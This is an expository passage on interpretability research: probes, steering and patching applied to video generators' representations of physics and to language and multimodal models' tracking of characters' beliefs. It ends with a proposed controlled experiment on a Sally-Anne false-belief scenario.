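A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. One method, steering, pushes the activations along w during generation to see whether the video changes as predicted. Another, patching, runs the model on a counterfactual pair and copies an internal state from one run into the other. Suppose we take a state from a run in which Sally believes the marble is in the box and copy it into a run in which she believes it is in the basket. If she then goes to the box, that state affects where she searches. Both methods need controls, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance will change the video somehow.

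A probe can also fail to find information that the network contains and uses, because the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

### Possible and impossible events

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether video generators distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They ran the generation procedure backwards on videos from the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, and trained probes on three open models to classify each video.

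Probes on the smallest model, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81.27% accuracy, compared with 71.36% for probes on the video-analysis network V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Probes on the latents that go into the generators did no better than chance. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the denoising network had constructed the signal itself as a by-product of learning to generate video, which is how proponents expect a theory of mind to emerge.

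The models did less well on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where they all scored between about 55% and 68%. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers ran WAN-1.3B backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the reconstructed video still looked much the same. A failure to find any trace of belief might have a similar technical cause.

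Esmati and colleagues also added noise to each of the model's 30 transformer blocks in turn while it generated video, then used their probes to judge how plausible the results were. Noise in the early blocks, especially the third to fifth, reduced plausibility the most, but plausibility was easiest to read at around block 22. The block where a quantity is easiest to read may therefore not be the best place to change it. However, noise in an early block also passes through every later block, and might do more harm for that reason alone.

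### Speed, momentum and gravity

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (*Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, 2026) probed three larger open models for exact quantities. They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight, added noise, and ran each model once with an empty prompt. The table gives R² for probes on the activations at the ball when signal and noise were equally strong. The figures in brackets are for probes on the model's input at the same place.

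| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of two colliding balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Gravity acting on a ball in flight | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |

Gravity is the most relevant case here. Its strength varied from clip to clip, and no single frame shows it, so the network had to combine the ball's positions at several moments. It stored the result in the patches around the ball, which made up 1–2% of the total. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole clip instead of these patches, R² for gravity fell to between 0.13 and 0.23. A character's belief also depends on events spread over a clip, and this result suggests looking for it in the patches around the character's body.

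The probes for Wan and CogVideoX also worked in changed scenes, for example when a soda can replaced the ball or the camera moved. After the researchers adjusted each probe's scale using ten clips of the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

To test whether the models use the direction encoded in their activations, Kneifl and colleagues took starting noise that produced a ball rolling left and pushed the activations towards "right" during the first quarter of denoising. The ball rolled right in 45% of clips with Wan, 35% with CogVideoX and 31% with Open-Sora. Prompting for a ball that rolls right worked in 30% of clips with Wan and fewer than 5% with the others. Pushing the activations towards "left" never made the ball roll right.

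That control rules out that any push sends the ball right, but it also shows how crude the intervention was. A leftward push should have kept these balls rolling left, yet only 77% of Wan's clips, 50% of CogVideoX's and 33% of Open-Sora's still clearly showed a ball doing so. The researchers also couldn't steer speed, momentum or gravity. They did show that probes can find a quantity that no frame displays, and that changing activations can change what an object does.

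This doesn't show that the same models represent beliefs, because gravity affects nearly everything that moves in training footage, while false beliefs affect only a few scenes. Representing a quantity also doesn't mean that a model applies the right law to it. Esmati and colleagues accurately read starting speeds in the simulated videos made by Kang and colleagues, whose own models had failed at unfamiliar speeds.

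### What the input already contains

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, questioned what such comparisons establish. At every step, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished clip. In the notation used earlier, the estimate is

ẑ = zₜ − t · v(zₜ, t, c)

The network computes v from its activations. If a probe on the activations is more accurate than a probe on the estimate, the estimate may still contain the same information in a form that is harder for a probe to extract.

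Ghorbani tested this on models that generate the movements of a human skeleton from text, where the physics of every estimate can be calculated exactly from the joint positions. He recorded 6,000 motions from two versions of one model and 3,000 from another. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on one version's best layer predicted how well balanced the final motion would be, with an R² of 0.84. Calculating balance from the estimate gave 0.78, and a linear probe on the estimate gave 0.72. The layers seemed to contain information about the final motion's balance that the estimate lacked.

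The advantage disappeared when he tuned flexible readouts for the estimate and the layer with equal care. The estimate scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and combining them was no better than the estimate alone. He had hoped to find hidden knowledge. The clear exception was how fast a jumping body would fall, where adding a layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 early in denoising, but most of this gain had gone by 60% of the way through.

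Ghorbani also re-examined the finding that video latents contain no sign of whether an event is possible. Esmati and colleagues had averaged their transformer activations over the whole clip, and Ghorbani averaged the latents the same way. Averaging largely removes a brief event such as an object vanishing. When he instead measured the size of the change from frame to frame in each cell of a four-by-four grid, a linear readout of these sizes picked the possible video from a pair 78% of the time. The latents therefore did contain the information. They had to, because a network can't add information about a video that its inputs don't contain.

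Ghorbani's best readout of the latent classified 62% of single videos correctly, well below Esmati's 81.27%, although the two figures come from different sets of videos. The network may therefore still make plausibility much easier to read, but the claim that the signal is absent from the input is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to beliefs. A video in which Sally leaves and Anne moves the marble contains everything a viewer needs to infer that Sally is mistaken about where it is. Researchers therefore need to show that the network combines the relevant events into an internal state and uses that state to generate Sally's actions, but they don't need to show that the belief is missing from the input.

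### Beliefs in language models

The best examples of how to do this come from research on language models. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk. In some versions Noor sees the swap, and in others she doesn't. Each story came with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and the statement could be true or false in fact and true or false according to Noor. All four combinations occurred, so a probe that detected only the facts could not have identified what Noor believed.

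Probes could read the character's view from a small group of attention heads in the middle layers with more than 80% accuracy, but most of the model's heads carried no readable information about it. The researchers then steered the most informative heads towards the character's view and away from the facts. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Steering in random directions had almost no effect.

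The steering might only have made the model less likely to give the factual answer, regardless of what Noor had seen. Before steering, the model gave that answer in roughly two thirds of the false-belief stories and nearly all the true-belief ones. The same steering could therefore have changed more answers in the false-belief stories, where the model's preference for the factual answer was weaker.

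Zhu and colleagues also took the direction they had found when the model inferred beliefs from what a character saw, and applied it to two other tasks. When the model had to predict what the character would do, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer a belief from an action, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. The tasks seem to share some internal mechanisms, though the effect was modest.

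*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which a language model works out what a character believes, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In the test stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to state what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers copied the model's internal states between pairs of stories.

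In one pair of stories, the answer to the first was "coffee" and the answer to the second was "tea". Copying a state from a late layer of the second run into the first changed the answer to "tea", as expected if the state contained the answer itself. Copying from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the first story and tea was the first drink in the second, so the earlier state had encoded something like "the first drink mentioned", which the model used to look up the drink. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers had used their account of the mechanism to predict an answer that would otherwise be very strange.

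Other stories included a sentence about whether one character could see the other. Copying the model's representation of that sentence from a story in which he could see the other character into one in which he could not changed the model's answer about his belief from "unknown" to what he would have seen. The model therefore used information about who could see whom to work out what each character believed.

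Prakash and colleagues called this good evidence of a systematic solution, and for these stories it is. But the lookup method connects characters, objects and drinks by the order in which they appear, and a model could equally use it to track who poured what. The stories also stated outright who could see whom. A video model would have to work that out from where people stand and which way they face.

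### Beliefs in models that analyse video

Some multimodal language models, which answer questions about images or video, are closer to video generators than text-only models are. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on GridToM, a set of animations with text in which two triangles move between coloured rooms. The yellow triangle enters a room and either closes the door or leaves it open. The white triangle then moves to a different room, and the model has to choose where the yellow triangle believes the white one is.

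Probes on many attention heads distinguished what the yellow triangle could know from the full facts. Steering those heads increased the share of matched pairs in which the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief question correctly, from 0.8% to 22.0% for LLaVA-Next-Video and from 23.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2-VL.

Those gains did not make LLaVA better than chance. The two questions in a pair have opposite answers, so random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. LLaVA had been giving the same answer to both questions in nearly every pair, and steering mostly stopped it from doing so. For the false-belief probes, the researchers contrasted videos showing only what the yellow triangle could see with videos showing everything, so a probe could have learned to detect missing parts of the picture instead of a belief.

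*Video-Only ToM* (2026) found that the internal representations of multimodal models were coherent within each theory-of-mind task but differed between tasks. A probe that succeeds on one kind of false-belief task may therefore have found something specific to that task.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could apply the methods used on rolling balls to Sally and her marble. A simulator would show Sally facing a table with one container on the left and one on the right. Anne may move the marble while Sally watches. Sally then turns her back, and Anne may move it again. Anne closes both lids, Sally turns round, and the clip ends before she reaches for anything.

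The clip has to stop before Sally opens a container because the network processes the whole clip at once. Kneifl and colleagues found that activations from before a collision already contained much of the information about the balls' speeds after it. If the clip showed Sally opening a container, a probe could detect that movement in activations from earlier frames, and the result could be mistaken for a representation of her belief.

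The obvious design, with 100 clips for each combination of moved or not moved and seen or unseen, has a flaw. Sally is mistaken only when Anne moves the marble unseen, so her belief matches the facts in 300 of the 400 clips. A probe that read only the marble's true location would score 75% on her belief. Making the seen move and the unseen move separate events solves this:

| Marble starts | Anne moves it while Sally watches | Anne moves it behind Sally's back | Sally believes | Marble is really |
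|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | No | Left | Left |
| Left | Yes | No | Right | Right |
| Left | No | Yes | Left | Right |
| Left | Yes | Yes | Right | Left |
| Right | No | No | Right | Right |
| Right | Yes | No | Left | Left |
| Right | No | Yes | Right | Left |
| Right | Yes | Yes | Left | Right |

With 50 clips of each of the eight versions, Sally's belief is statistically independent of both where the marble is and where it started. A probe for either of those locations would score 50% on her belief. The clips could use 50 different rooms, with each room appearing once in each version. Researchers should test each probe only on rooms that weren't in its training data, so that it can't score well by relying on details such as the furniture.

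Researchers would run the clips through an open model with an empty prompt, as Kneifl and colleagues did, and probe the activations at Sally's body after she turns back. Chance is 50%. If the 400 results were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be unlikely to arise by chance. Because each room appears eight times, the results are not fully independent, and the true standard error is somewhat larger.

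Several simpler readouts should have the same chance to succeed:

- *Pose and gaze.* A probe on Sally's joint positions and head direction should score 50%. To make this possible, she has to look straight ahead in every clip instead of following the marble with her eyes. Pose alone supports many social judgments, so this check matters.
- *The input at the same place.* A probe on the noisy latent at Sally's body should also fail, since she looks the same whatever she believes.
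- *The input as a whole.* A flexible readout of the full latent could succeed, because the clip shows what Sally saw. If she always turned away at the same moment, even a linear probe could read the marble's position in that frame. The timing should therefore vary.
- *The model's own estimate.* Ghorbani's results show that researchers should tune this readout as carefully as the probe on the activations.

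If the probe on the activations succeeded at Sally's body and no other probe did, the network would have moved information about what she saw to the place where it draws her. That would be promising, but it wouldn't show that the information affects what she does.

### Changing what Sally believes

To test that, researchers would need to fix the opening footage, have the model generate the rest of the scene, and record which container Sally opens first. They would start by doing this without any intervention. If she chose at random, or always went to the marble's real location, a belief that could be read from inside the model would have no visible effect for an intervention to change.

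If she usually acted on her belief, the researchers would push the activations at her body from "left" to "right", using the same starting noise. If she then opened the right-hand container in 50 of 100 clips, compared with 20 of 100 without the push, the 30-point difference would be more than four standard errors. A random push and a push along the direction for the marble's true location should have much less effect.

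The marble's location is just as important. If the push changed only Sally's belief, the marble should stay where Anne left it. When the marble is on the left and Sally searches the right-hand container, she should find it empty. If the marble's location changes along with where she searches, the push changed the scene instead. A second character who watched everything should also still search in the correct place.

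Patching could reveal what the state encodes, as the unexpected "beer" did. Researchers could copy Sally's activations from a clip in which she believes the marble is in a red box on the right into a second clip in which the red box is on the left. If she then went to the red box, the state would encode the container. If she went to the right, it would encode a side or the direction of her next reach. Researchers would need to test two versions of the second clip, one in which she originally believes the marble is on the left and one in which she believes it is on the right, so that each account predicts a change in one of them.

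Steering may be the hardest part to get working. Kneifl and colleagues succeeded only when they used a separate direction for every patch of the video, so Sally and the containers would probably have to stay in roughly the same part of the frame.

### Beliefs gained in other ways

Even if all this worked, the state might record only where Sally last saw the marble (the "last place looked" rule). In these 400 clips, that is always where she believes it is. The chimpanzee experiments had the same logical problem. Researchers can make progress on it by training the probe on the original clips and testing it, without retraining, on situations where Sally believes the marble is somewhere other than where she last saw it.

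In one new set, a friend would point to a container after Sally turned back, sometimes the wrong one. Sally would then believe the marble was somewhere she had never seen it. In matching clips, the friend would point while Sally wasn't looking, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting where the arm points. A label on the lid, or a trail of wet footprints leading to one container, would give Sally the same belief through cues that look quite different. A later set could adapt the goggles experiment, using a screen that is sometimes see-through.

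Another set would replace the marble with something Sally wants to avoid, such as a wasp. She would then open the container she believes doesn't hold the wasp. Unlike the original clips, this set would separate her belief from the movement she is about to make. The table shows how an ideal probe trained on the original clips would score on her belief in each set, depending on what it had learned to detect.

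| What the probe reads | Original clips | Friend points | Wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marble's or wasp's true location | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Which way Sally will reach | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Where she last saw the marble or wasp | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Where she believes it is | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for pointing assume that the friend's choice is unrelated both to where the marble is and to where Sally last saw it, so real scores would not match them exactly. If a probe passed the wasp test but failed the pointing test, the result would fit the minimal theory of mind, in which an agent registers an object where she last encountered it. A probe that passed both would have found a state that combines different kinds of evidence and leads to different actions depending on what Sally wants. If steering that state also worked in all three sets, a behaviour rule that explained the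 results would need much the same structure as a belief.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Open models may be too weak, simulated people may look too unlike the training footage, and 400 clips may be too few for a probe with thousands of weights. Ghorbani addressed a similar worry by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the activations and checking that his method could detect it. The same check would show how strong a trace of Sally's belief must be for these probes to detect it. The researchers should also probe for something the model almost certainly represents, such as which way Sally is facing. If that probe failed too, the method would probably be at fault.
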